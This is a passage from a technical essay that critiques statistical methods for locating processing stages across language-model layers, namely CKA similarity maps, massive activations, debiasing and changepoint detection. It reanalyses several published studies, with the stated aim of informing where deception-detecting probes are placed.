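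This may explain some of the published maps. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activation arises in the first layer and persists through almost all the others, so a map that included the first token would be nearly uniform except at its ends. Goel and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. If their map did include the first token, its uniformity is weak evidence about the other tokens, and the first token could be obscuring the switch that Haim and McNamee located at about two thirds of the depth. The sharp boundary that Miele and colleagues found is also consistent with an outlier that appears and then persists.

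A boundary of this kind still marks a real change in the model. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP writes to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others. Attention heads also stopped concentrating on the token, so it no longer acted as an attention sink, a token that draws attention without contributing content. The researchers propose that massive activations divide a model into three phases: mixing information between tokens (the first 20% of the depth), compression (up to 85%) and refinement.

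Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer some evidence that the phases depend on massive activations. They studied models that pass through the same layers several times. One of these, Huginn-0125, rescales the residual stream at every layer, which they believe suppresses massive activations, and its pattern of mixing matched no ordinary model they knew of. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while the attention sinks remain, so the phases may not need massive activations. Either way, massive activations appear at the same layer for every text, on a token with almost no content, so they are a poor guide to where honest and deceptive answers become distinguishable.

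### The choice of tokens

Researchers can give each token's activations their own row, average the activations across each text, or keep only those of the last token. This choice can create, hide or move a boundary between stages, partly because it determines how much massive activations affect the score.

Last-token maps mostly avoid the problem, since massive activations usually occur at the start of a text. The three blocks that Sawmya and colleagues found in Pythia-12B from last tokens therefore probably have another cause. But massive activations also appear on delimiters, so a last-token map may still be affected when prompts end with one.

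When a text's token vectors are averaged, a massive activation can make the average depend mostly on the text's length. Suppose the first token's vector has norm 1,000 and every other token's has norm 1. The first token contributes a vector of norm 10 to the average of a 100-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 1. Text length then becomes the main difference between texts at every layer with the massive activation, so those layers score as similar. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens fixes this, because the first token then adds nearly the same vector to every average and centring removes it.

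*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) identifies a separate problem with averaging, which is that the similarity score depends on text length. To avoid this, the paper compares texts at matching token positions, but some of the resulting CKA scores are suspiciously high. In Mistral-7B, the average score between English sentences and their French counterparts was 0.9997, although the two languages seldom put the same word in the same position. A dominant first token would produce a score this high.

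*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) gives some idea of the practical consequences, because its method uses layer similarity to decide which layers to fuse when compressing a model. The table compares the perplexity of models compressed using averaged-token maps and all-token maps. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text.

| Model | Share of variance in the top 5% of token positions | Perplexity, averaged tokens | Perplexity, all tokens |
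|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 26.65 | 36.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15.8% | 35.25 | 41.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 32.16 | 29.86 |

The two maps disagreed about which layers looked interchangeable, and neither map was better for every model. The paper attributes Mistral's result to its sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of text, so that averaging loses information concentrated in a few positions. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only one such model. The low figure for Llama is also hard to reconcile with the very large first-token activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in a closely related model, unless the texts lacked the opening marker or the two teams measured variance differently.

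### Few inputs and many features

Using one row per text leaves few rows, which causes a different problem. Two unrelated tables of random numbers should score 0, but CKA gives them a high score when features outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation that, for two tables with n inputs and d features each, simplifies to

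CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity score of 0.976 between two tables of random data with 200 inputs and 8,192 features, exactly as the formula predicts. The score is high because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to one another. Each input therefore resembles only itself in both tables, which makes the tables appear similar.

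This bias is smaller for real activations because their variance lies in far fewer directions. Tang and colleagues compared unrelated language models on 200 questions, using the last token at layer 18. The average score was 0.718, and correcting the bias lowered it only to 0.646.

The layers in a similarity map usually have the same width and process the same inputs, so the bias raises every score. It raises low scores the most, which makes the dips at boundaries shallower and can hide them. If the effective dimension changes with depth, the bias can also move or create a boundary. By the same approximation, with 200 inputs, two unrelated layers would score about 0.2 if their variance were spread evenly over 50 directions and about 0.5 if it were spread over 200.

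### Changes that matter to a probe

CKA can also miss a change that sharply lowers a probe's accuracy. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early encoder, starting with the smallest. Only after they had deleted 97% of the components did CKA show a larger difference than it normally shows between two models trained from different random starts. By then, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

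This fault hides boundaries, including those most relevant to a monitor, where a faint deception signal appears or disappears.

### Remedies and their limits

Debiased CKA corrects for small samples by leaving out each input's similarity with itself and adjusting the centring to match. The score can then range from -1 to 1. On Tang and colleagues' random data, it was 0.001 instead of 0.976. On the five-input example, debiasing lowers the score from 0.91 to -0.01. But adding a sixth input with the value 10 at both layers raises debiased CKA to 0.94, because the correction doesn't remove the two outliers' similarity to each other. Dominant inputs tend to come in groups, and Nguyen and colleagues' blocks appeared even though they used an unbiased estimator throughout. A map built from the tokens of many texts has the same problem, since the first token of every text has huge activations.

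Debiasing doesn't remove similarity that comes from the texts. When Tang and colleagues gave seven language models random weights, pairs still had an average debiased CKA of 0.46, presumably in part because the models processed the same questions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a more general correction that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs in one table many times, recompute the score each time, and set the real score to zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Within a single model, however, neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their scores will easily pass. The procedure tests only whether two layers are related at all, so it can't establish that a boundary lies between them.

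Researchers can deal with dominant inputs directly by removing the first token, the most dominant texts or the few huge coordinates. They have to decide how much to remove, and the amount needed varied from 1% to as much as 10% between Nguyen and colleagues' training runs. Scaling every vector to the same length is a weaker fix because dominant inputs also point in a similar direction. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, scaling made the blocks fainter but didn't eliminate them. Massive activations affect how attention works, so removing them may also erase a real boundary. Computing the map with and without the first token would at least identify any boundary that depends on that token alone.

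A second measure helps if it has different weaknesses. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how instructions change a model's processing, supplements CKA with cosine similarity, Procrustes distance and direct changes to activations. Zhong and colleagues found that CKA and cosine similarity agree in LLaDA-8B. This agreement is useful because averaging cosine similarity over tokens gives each token equal weight, so one token with huge activations can't determine the result.

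Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In Ding and colleagues' test, it detected the damage earlier than CKA but still late, after about 85% of the components had been removed and when probe accuracy was 70%. Outliers can also distort it. In the five-input example, the distance is 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 2, so it too makes the layers look nearly identical.

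Gröger and colleagues favour measures that depend only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. Their chance score is low, about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, and an outlier's distance from the rest hardly affects them. These measures could still miss a faint deception signal. When activations vary along many directions, even the nearest inputs are far apart, so a small difference along one more direction would seldom change which ones are neighbours.

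## Changepoint detection on a series of layers

Correcting a similarity score does not determine where one stage ends and the next begins, or whether such a boundary exists. Changepoint detection, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, looks for positions in an ordered series where the properties of the series change. The series is usually ordered by time, but for a language model it is ordered by layer number.

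*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) describes each method by its cost function, which measures how uneven a segment of the series is; its search method for finding the boundaries that minimize the total cost; and its limit on the number of boundaries. Anyone studying layers also has to turn the similarity map into a series, and how they do this determines what counts as a change.

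### Turning a similarity map into a series

The simplest series is the distance between neighbouring layers, 1 − CKA, which has 31 values for a 32-layer model. A changepoint in this series is a depth where the layers start to alter the activations faster or slower, which isn't the same as the edge of a bright square on a heatmap. For example, the sharp boundary that Miele and colleagues found in a masked diffusion model appears as one distance of 0.838 with low values on both sides. Many researchers require every segment to contain at least three values, in which case no segment can contain only this one.

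Goel and colleagues used whole rows of the similarity matrix, which avoids this problem. A changepoint method would treat each row as a point and group consecutive rows into runs, instead of looking for peaks between neighbours. Each boundary would then depend on all the layers in the two runs it separates.

### Cost and penalty

The most common cost is squared error: subtract a segment's average from each of its values, square the differences and add them up. The researcher then looks for the boundaries that minimise

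C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm

where C is the cost of a segment, m is the number of boundaries and β is the penalty for each one. Without a penalty, the cheapest division puts every layer in a segment of its own, with no error at all. Truong and colleagues note that a penalty that is too small produces boundaries from mere noise, while one that is too large leaves only the biggest changes, or none. Researchers can also fix m in advance, but they then get m boundaries from any data.

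Two invented series of eight neighbour distances show how much depends on the penalty. Both have an average of 0.215.

- Step: 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13, 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33
- Ramp: 0.075, 0.115, 0.155, 0.195, 0.235, 0.275, 0.315, 0.355

The step series jumps after the fourth value. The ramp rises by 0.04 from each value to the next, with no jump. The table gives the smallest squared error for each number of stages.

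| Stages | Error, step series | Error, ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0810 | 0.0672 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0032 |

One split removes 99% of the error in the step series, but it also removes 76% in the ramp. On the ramp, the number of stages depends entirely on the penalty. The first boundary reduces the error by 0.0512, the second by 0.0088 and the third by 0.0040, so a penalty of 0.06 gives one stage, 0.01 gives two and 0.005 gives three.

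It helps to check how much the penalty can vary without changing the number of stages found. On the step series, every penalty between 0.0003 and 0.08 gives two stages, a range of more than 250-fold. On the ramp, only penalties between 0.0088 and 0.0512 give two stages, a range of about sixfold. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies how the output of groups of AI agents drifts over time, includes a similar check, counting the changepoints at several penalties and listing those that remain at the largest penalty.

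Textbook penalties don't solve the problem. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2012) gives two standard ones, 2p (Akaike's criterion, AIC) and p log n (the Bayesian criterion, BIC), where p is the number of parameters each boundary adds and n is the length of the series. With squared error, the second becomes pσ² log n, which requires an estimate of the noise variance σ². One way to estimate it is to take half the average squared difference between neighbouring values. On the ramp, this counts the steady rise as noise and gives a variance of 0.0008. The penalty is then 0.0017 for p = 1 or 0.0033 for p = 2, and either value divides the ramp into four stages. The formula assumes flat segments with independent noise, and a trend violates that assumption.

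### Searching for the cheapest division

Binary segmentation finds the best single boundary in the series, keeps it if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, and repeats the procedure on each part. Killick and colleagues call it arguably the most established search method, but point out that it may miss the optimal division. This happens on the ramp with a penalty of 0.005, where the first boundary falls in the middle. Splitting either half then reduces the error by 0.0064, so the procedure splits both and ends with four stages. The optimal division has three stages, of three, three and two values, but binary segmentation can't reach it because it never moves its first boundary.

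Dynamic programming always finds the cheapest division. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s values. The last segment must start somewhere, so

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) + β]

with F(0) = −β, because the first segment needs no boundary. The computer works through the series from s = 1 to the end, reusing each result in the later ones. Even a model with 80 layers has only 3,240 possible segments, so the whole search is almost instant.

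Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (pruned exact linear time), gives the same answer as this search with less computation. With squared error, once F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) is at least F(s), a last segment starting after t can never give a lower total cost than one starting after s, so PELT drops t from all later steps. They designed it for long series in which the number of changes grows with the data, such as longer stretches of a genome. With a few dozen layers, its speed makes no practical difference. Using PELT therefore doesn't make a paper on layers more rigorous, because the result depends on the series, the cost function and the penalty.

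### Kernel costs

Squared error detects changes in the average. A kernel cost replaces it with a similarity function k, and with a suitable k it can also detect changes in spread or shape. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, define the cost of a segment of n values as

C = Σₜ k(yₜ, yₜ) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

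which is low when the values in the segment resemble one another. They use it to divide documents by topic, with k either a bell-shaped function of the distance between two sentences' vectors or their cosine similarity.

CKA can serve as k for layers because it is the cosine of the angle between two layers' tables of input similarities. The cost of a block of n layers is then n × (1 − average CKA within the block), where the average includes each layer's score of 1 with itself. Minimising this cost amounts to looking for the brightest squares on the heatmap. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) fixes the number of blocks in advance and maximises a related score.

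A rough calculation from Miele and colleagues' published averages gives their 12 layers a cost of about 5.8 as one block and about 0.8 when split between layers 5 and 6. A 12-layer version of the idealised stack without stages, where CKA is i/j, has a cost of 5.5 undivided and 3.5 after the best single split. The evidence of a stage is therefore the larger reduction in Miele and colleagues' layers, 87% compared with 36%. The position of their boundary is not evidence, because the best split of the stack without stages also falls between layers 5 and 6.

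### Finding a boundary and showing that one exists

These methods all locate boundaries, but they don't establish that any exist. In an example from outside neural networks, *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the monthly shares of 17 topics in Reddit discussions of AI in education from November 2022 to April 2026. When the researchers requested between one and five breaks, binary segmentation and dynamic programming both returned the number requested and placed the breaks at the same dates. PELT found no break at any penalty from 5 to 50. The researchers used two breaks to divide the discussion into three phases, and took PELT's result to mean that the shifts between phases were gradual.

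Neither result is strong evidence for or against breaks in the series. The fixed-number methods would have returned the requested number of breaks from any series, and they agreed on the dates because they minimised the same objective function. The penalties were probably too large for PELT to report any breaks. Three percentage points is a generous estimate of how far each topic's share typically differed from its average, since the largest topic averages 12%. If the shares were entered as fractions, the total squared error for 17 topics over 42 months would then be 17 × 42 × 0.03², or 0.64. A penalty of 5 is nearly eight times the error that all possible boundaries together could remove.

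A method that can return no boundary is better than one that always returns one, but it still isn't a statistical test. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers as idle when their cosine similarity to a neighbour exceeds a preset threshold. On some datasets, no layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct exceeded it, and the paper concludes that the model has no idle layers there. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to training checkpoints and finds a break in its index at step 256 for Pythia-410M and none for the larger Pythia-1.4B. Interpreting either result requires knowing how often the same settings would find a boundary in a series without one.

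A permutation test gives an error rate of this kind, but its null hypothesis is that order doesn't matter, which nobody believes about layers. The researcher shuffles the values many times, finds the best split each time, and counts how often it reduces the error by at least as much as the best split of the real series. For the step series, this happens only when the four low values all come first or all come last. There are 70 ways to choose their positions and two of them qualify, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029. The ramp gives exactly the same p-value, because its best split also separates the four lowest values from the four highest, so the test can't distinguish a step from a ramp.

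With more layers, a smooth series gives even stronger false evidence of stages. In a 32-layer stack without stages, the distances between neighbouring layers are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/32. The best single split falls after the third value and removes 73% of the squared error. Only 2 in 4,495 shuffled versions do as well, so p is about 0.0004. A researcher could easily report a highly significant early stage covering the first four layers, even though the model has no stages.

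### Why layers are a difficult case

Changepoint theory mostly concerns long series. Truong and colleagues explain that a method is consistent if it finds the right number of changes, and their relative positions, as the series is sampled more finely. Even then, the exact index of a change may stay uncertain. A trained model has a fixed number of layers, typically 30 to 80. Running more texts through it makes each CKA score more precise but doesn't add a measurement between layers 20 and 21.

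Neighbouring layers also depend strongly on each other, since they share most of the residual stream. Gahtan and colleagues express this dependence with a formula that statisticians use to work out how many independent observations a correlated series is worth:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers and ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart. If the layers were unrelated, D would equal L. In the idealised stack without stages, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. In real models with at least 7 billion parameters, it ranged from 1.15 to 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking D as a literal count of independent layers, because the formula assumes that the series has the same properties throughout. But a test that treats 32 layers as 32 independent observations still badly overstates the evidence. The distances between neighbouring layers may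 depend on one another less than the layers do, but each distance still shares a layer with the next.

Existing theory for dependent series is of little help here. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez prove that their method works when values more than m steps apart are independent. The residual stream doesn't meet this condition, because an early layer's update can stay in it to the end. Their guarantee also requires a very large penalty. For 32 layers, with m = 1 and similarities capped at 1, the penalty is about 870. The cost of the whole series can't exceed 32, so the method would never report a boundary. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez describe the theory as conservative and advise against using it to set the penalty in practice.

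The first and last layers cause trouble of their own. The early layers change the stream most in relative terms because little has accumulated yet, and the last ones prepare it for the readout. Some boundary rules also favour the ends. A split with n₁ values before it and n₂ after it reduces squared error by

(n₁n₂ / n) × (difference between the two averages)²

The first factor is largest in the middle and compensates for the unreliability of an average of only one or two values. Without it, chance alone makes boundaries more likely to fall near the ends of the series. In a series of 32 independent random values, the difference between the two averages is typically almost three times as large for a split after the first value as for one in the middle.

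*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) seems to contain an example of this, although its series runs over training steps rather than layers. For 67 grammatical patterns, the researchers measured how much higher a small model's surprisal was on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, and looked for the step at which the gap changed. One of their methods picks the largest difference between averages, without the first factor, and the other uses a kernel cost. For one causative-verb pattern, the first method put the change at step 30,000 of a 30,800-step run, and the second put it at step 8,200. For the nine patterns that the model learned late, the average change points were steps 20,367 and 6,994, respectively. The first method often chose a step near the start or end of training, even though they had excluded a few checkpoints at each end.

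Trimming the ends of a layer series can remove these effects, but it can also remove a real stage that covers only the first or last few layers. Running the analysis with and without those layers shows which boundaries depend on them.

Researchers can also go wrong by testing a boundary on the data that suggested it. On the ramp, someone might notice the best split and run an ordinary t-test on the values before and after it. The averages are 0.135 and 0.295, and the test gives p of about 0.005. This result is misleading because the test wrongly assumes that the researcher chose the split before seeing the data, and that the values on each side vary randomly around a constant level. Choosing the boundary on half of the input texts and testing it on the other half fixes only the first problem, because both halves pass through the same layers and the ramp appears in both.

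### Comparisons that can tell a step from a ramp

The simplest way to test a boundary against smooth change is to fit both a split and a straight line, then compare their errors. The line fits the ramp better, with no error against 0.016 for one split. The split fits the step series better, with an error of 0.001 against 0.0138 for the best-fitting line, which is the ramp itself. Because the split has three adjustable quantities (two levels and a position) and the line has two, the line should be preferred when the errors are close.

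Subtracting the trend first and then looking for changepoints is less safe. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* does this before running PELT. On the ramp it works perfectly, because nothing remains. On the step series, subtracting the best line leaves

0.025, 0.005, −0.045, −0.065, 0.065, 0.045, −0.005, −0.025

One split in the middle now reduces the fitting error by only 0.0032, compared with 0.08 before. With a penalty above about 0.0043, the best division has no boundary, and with a smaller penalty it has at least three. No penalty value gives the single correct boundary, so it is better to fit the trend and the boundaries together.

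A straight line is also too weak a baseline, since real profiles can curve without breaking. *The Ignition Index* fits probe accuracy across the layers of 12 models with a four-parameter sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from one level to another. The curve's steepness can vary from a slow drift to a near-step, so a researcher can estimate how sharp a transition is without assuming that it is abrupt. The transitions were shallower for a harder grammatical task. However, a rise that happens entirely between two neighbouring layers looks the same as a perfect step, so its exact steepness can't be measured. Lombardo and colleagues could likewise have compared their smooth curves with the three phases from their knee-finding rule.

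Simulation can turn this comparison into a test with a known error rate. The procedure would be:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the real series.
2. Generate many artificial series by adding noise to the curve, with the same size and the same correlation between neighbours as in the real data.
3. Run the complete search on each artificial series, including the choice of where to put the boundary.
4. Set the penalty so that only a small share of the artificial series, such as 2%, produce any boundary.

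Repeating the search in step 3 accounts for having chosen the boundary from the data. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do something similar for the steps of a model's written reasoning. They estimate after each step how likely the model is to reach its eventual answer, then use PELT to find sudden jumps. They set the penalty so that 2% of simulated flat series produce a false alarm, and check for trends inside the segments. To avoid counting real but trivial changes, they count a jump only if it probably exceeds a minimum size. For layers, the simulated series would have to drift smoothly instead of staying flat.

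The right kind of drift to simulate isn't obvious. The i/j formula is a natural start, but Gahtan and colleagues explicitly say that it isn't a null distribution, and they tried more realistic references. When the reference matched the measured sizes of the updates, the layers of all sixteen models were still more alike than the reference's. When it also matched the average similarity between updates, the real layers were less alike than the reference's. A simulation based on either reference would have the wrong amount of change. Copies of the model with random weights are another option. They show which boundaries the architecture produces by itself, but a trained model's differences from them could still be smooth across layers.

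The other source of variation is the choice of input texts. Resampling texts preserves the order of the layers and the dependence between them, so it suits this problem better than shuffling layers. Researchers redraw the texts, recompute the CKA series and repeat the search, as *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) does 1,000 times with a peak-finding rule. The spread of the results measures how precisely the texts determine the boundary's position, but not whether the boundary exists. If CKA rises as a smooth ramp and there are plenty of texts, the best split will fall in the middle in nearly every resample. Fitting the smooth alternative to every resample as well would show how reliably the split fits better.

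### A single split in Qwen3

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, applied a simple changepoint analysis to layer curves in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They built the curves with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, rather than with CKA. They picked the features that were more active when a model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, and averaged the activity of the top five of these features at each layer. The curve stayed fairly low through most of the model and rose sharply towards the end, as did the average length of the activation vectors.

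They drew the boundary at 75% depth in every model. To check this, they searched each curve for the split with the largest difference between the averages before and after it, and they report that this split consistently fell in about the last quarter of the layers. The search didn't penalize adding a split or compare it with a smooth trend, so it would have returned a boundary for any curve.

A curve with no break can produce the same result. If the score grows as the fourth power of relative depth, the split that minimises squared error falls at 77% of the depth. Zhang and colleagues describe their rule as equivalent to minimising the variation within segments, but the two differ by the factor n₁n₂/n, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of layers in the two segments and n is the total. Their rule maximises the difference between segment averages, so on this curve it splits off only the final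 layer. On a straight ramp, that difference is the same wherever the split falls. Both splits of the fourth-power curve lie in the last quarter of the depth, so the reported result is consistent with either a distinct late stage or a steady acceleration. The agreement between model sizes shows that the curves have a similar shape, but not whether that shape includes a break.

A follow-up experiment on Qwen3-14B used the 75% boundary. Shrinking unusually long activation vectors in the last quarter of the layers hurt the model's reasoning much more than shrinking the same number of randomly chosen vectors. This suggests that the long vectors matter there. Because the random vectors came from the same layers, the comparison can't show that anything begins at 75%.

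## How stable the boundaries are when the data or the method changes

Few researchers measure how far their boundaries move when they repeat the analysis. The most direct attempt is a 2026 study of eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its main result is that every model has two discrete boundaries, dividing the layers into local, intermediate and global segments. But in seven of the eight models, resampling moves each boundary across more than 60% of the model's depth.

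### Two boundaries in each of eight models

The researchers ran Wikipedia text through each model and computed three signals for every step from one layer to the next:

- **Similarity:** 1 − CKA, using activations averaged over tokens and a version of CKA corrected for small samples.
- **Language probes:** the relative change in the average score of small probes for seven properties of the text, such as parts of speech, named entities and sentence position.
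- **Attention:** how much the attention patterns of the two layers differ.

They normalised the signals, combined them into one weighted curve and took its prominent peaks as boundaries. Their theory predicts two boundaries, and they leave models with more than two to future work, so the number of boundaries is partly an assumption. To see how precise the positions were, they resampled 1,000 times. The intervals in the table contain the middle 95% of the resampled positions.

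| Model | Layers | First boundary | 95% interval (width) | Second boundary | 95% interval (width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 (22) | 23 | 8–30 (22) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 3–29 (26) | 28 | 11–37 (26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 2–24 (22) | 26 | 9–30 (21) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 (59) | 55 | 16–76 (60) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 | 3–23 (20) | 12 | 9–30 (21) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 2–2 (0) | 9 | 6–8 (2) |
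| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 2–21 (19) | 24 | 9–26 (17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 3–36 (33) | 28 | 12–45 (33) |

Only Qwen1.5-14B meets the study's standard for stable boundaries, but its second interval runs from layer 6 to layer 8 and excludes the reported boundary at layer 9. The first interval for Qwen1.5-7B also excludes its reported boundary. When an interval excludes the estimate, resampling shifts the result in one direction, which casts doubt on the estimate as well as its precision.

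### Diffuse transitions or random positions

The researchers attribute the wide intervals to diffuse transitions rather than a fault in the method, but the intervals seem too wide for that explanation. A gradual transition between layers 8 and 14 would scatter the resampled boundaries over roughly those seven layers, not from layer 2 to layer 24. In Llama-2-7B, the first and second boundaries each fall within the other's interval.

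The shapes of the curves don't fit the explanation well either. The Llama curves have the broad peaks it predicts, but most of the Qwen curves oscillate quickly, and their intervals are about as wide. On an oscillating curve, a small disturbance can make the boundary jump from one peak to a distant one of similar height, even if neither peak is broad.

The intervals look much like what random placement would give. Suppose someone picks two layers of a 32-layer model at random, both between layers 2 and 30 and at least three layers apart. Across the 351 possible pairs, the middle 95% of the earlier picks runs from layer 2 to layer 24, and that of the later picks from layer 8 to layer 30. These ranges match the published intervals for Llama-2-7B exactly. For the other six models with wide intervals, the same procedure, always stopping two layers before the end, comes within two layers of every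 published endpoint. The limits on spacing and on the first and last layers allowed are guesses about how a peak-finding rule behaves, but they matter little. Without them, the two ranges would be 1% to 84% and 16% to 99% of the depth.

Even if the researchers' explanation is right, it undermines their main claim, because a transition that takes up three quarters of Llama-3-70B's layers leaves little room for the stages on either side.

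Drawing new samples of texts wouldn't normally move a boundary this much, because CKA scores become precise with enough data. Gahtan and colleagues prove that the measured CKA between two layers converges to a fixed value as the number of independent inputs grows. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, reports stable CKA values at layers 1, 15 and 30. The researchers tested samples of 500 to 5,000 image-text pairs, with 1,000 resamples at each size. This supports the scores at those three layers, which were chosen beforehand, but doesn't test where a boundary would fall.

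Precise scores can still give an unstable boundary if two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose 1 − CKA is 0.050 at layer 10 and 0.049 at layer 23, and each value varies independently between resamples with a standard deviation of 0.001. Both scores are accurate to about 2%, but layer 23 will score higher in about 24% of resamples, which moves the boundary 13 layers. Resampled boundaries would cover almost the whole model, though, only if many layers were nearly tied. The study's appendix gives the number of resamples and the interval method but not what each resample redraws, so the procedure may have caused some of the scatter.

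The study also compared the detected boundaries with 20 sets of random ones by adding noise to the layers of each segment and measuring how much the model's writing changed. In three of the eight models, the random boundaries produced larger changes on average than the detected ones. The p-value was 1.00 for all eight models, which the researchers attribute to having too few trials.

Having too few trials can't explain that result. In Qwen1.5-14B, the change with the detected boundaries was 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the random trials. At most about a quarter of random trials can be that far above their average, so an ordinary permutation test would have given a much lower p-value. The test probably contains an error, and it provides no evidence for or against the boundaries.

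### Why a family's boundaries can agree

The researchers also claim that a model's family largely determines where its boundaries lie. They measure agreement with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the relative depths divided by their average. It is 0.095 for the first boundary and 0.067 for the second among the four Llama models, but 0.73 and 0.47 among the four Qwen models.

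The four Llama estimates of the first boundary agree more closely than their instability would suggest. Independent random picks of the kind described above would typically have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, while these estimates have one of about 4. Perhaps the bootstrap overstates the uncertainty. The estimates may also share errors, because the researchers used text from the same collection, the same probe tasks and the same peak rule for all four models. A quirk in any of these could move all four boundaries in the same direction. Giving each model a separate set of texts would test part of this explanation.

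The agreement also depends heavily on how the signals are combined. The next table shows the two boundaries that each signal gives when it has all the weight.

| Model | CKA | Language probes | Attention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6, 19 | 4, 23 | 10, 15 | 10, 23 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3, 7 | 15, 28 | 4, 21 | 15, 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6, 19 | 12, 26 | 5, 22 | 13, 26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3, 77 | 3, 55 | 4, 28 | 28, 55 |

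In every Llama model, the combined second boundary is the one from the language probes. The signal that determines the first boundary varies by model. In Llama-3-70B, all three signals put the first boundary at layer 3 or 4, but the combined curve puts it at layer 28, where the attention signal has its second boundary. With CKA alone, the coefficients of variation for Llama are 0.55 and 0.48, close to the Qwen values that the researchers regard as unstable. Across all eight models, the three signals differ by an average of 6 layers on the first boundary and 16 on the second.

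Four models are also too few to establish that a family's boundaries are stable. The published coefficients of variation were calculated using the number of models as the divisor. Using one less, as is usual for a small sample, raises them to 0.110 and 0.078. If relative depths in a family are normally distributed, four values are consistent with a true coefficient for the first boundary from about 0.06 to 0.41. The Llama models aren't four independent tests of an architecture's effect, since they share a developer and much of their design.

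Averages over all eight models are even less informative. The segments take up 23.6%, 38.4% and 38.0% of the depth on average, close to the 20%, 40% and 40% that the theory predicts, but the researchers describe this match as a statistical artefact because the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 models depart from the prediction in opposite directions. The last segment ranges from 14% of the depth in Qwen2.5-7B to 78% in Qwen1.5-14B.

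### Layers do differ across texts and training runs

Despite the trouble with exact boundaries, in at least one model the activations change faster in one region of layers across different datasets. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* compares each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the two layers on either side, using CKA on the last token. On five datasets of instructions, maths problems and comprehension or science questions, the activations changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15.

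Individual prompts vary more than dataset averages suggest. Goel and colleagues measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is high when the variation is spread over many directions and low when a few dominate. In Qwen3-4B, entropy differed greatly from prompt to prompt, especially in the first and last layers, so the best layers by this measure could depend on the prompt. To reduce these differences, they kept only the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain what came next. This lowered the variance between prompts by 36% to 48%, depending on the depth, so more than half remained. A map averaged over 200 conversations hides this variation, which matters because a monitor scores one conversation at a time.

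Retraining a model from a different random start is a harder test. Ding and colleagues compared two 12-layer BERT models that differed in this way. By CKA, layer 7 in one model was more similar to layer 7 in the other than to layers 4 or 10 in its own model. A layer's depth therefore has a reproducible effect on its activations, but this comparison is between layers three apart, which is a quarter of the model's depth.

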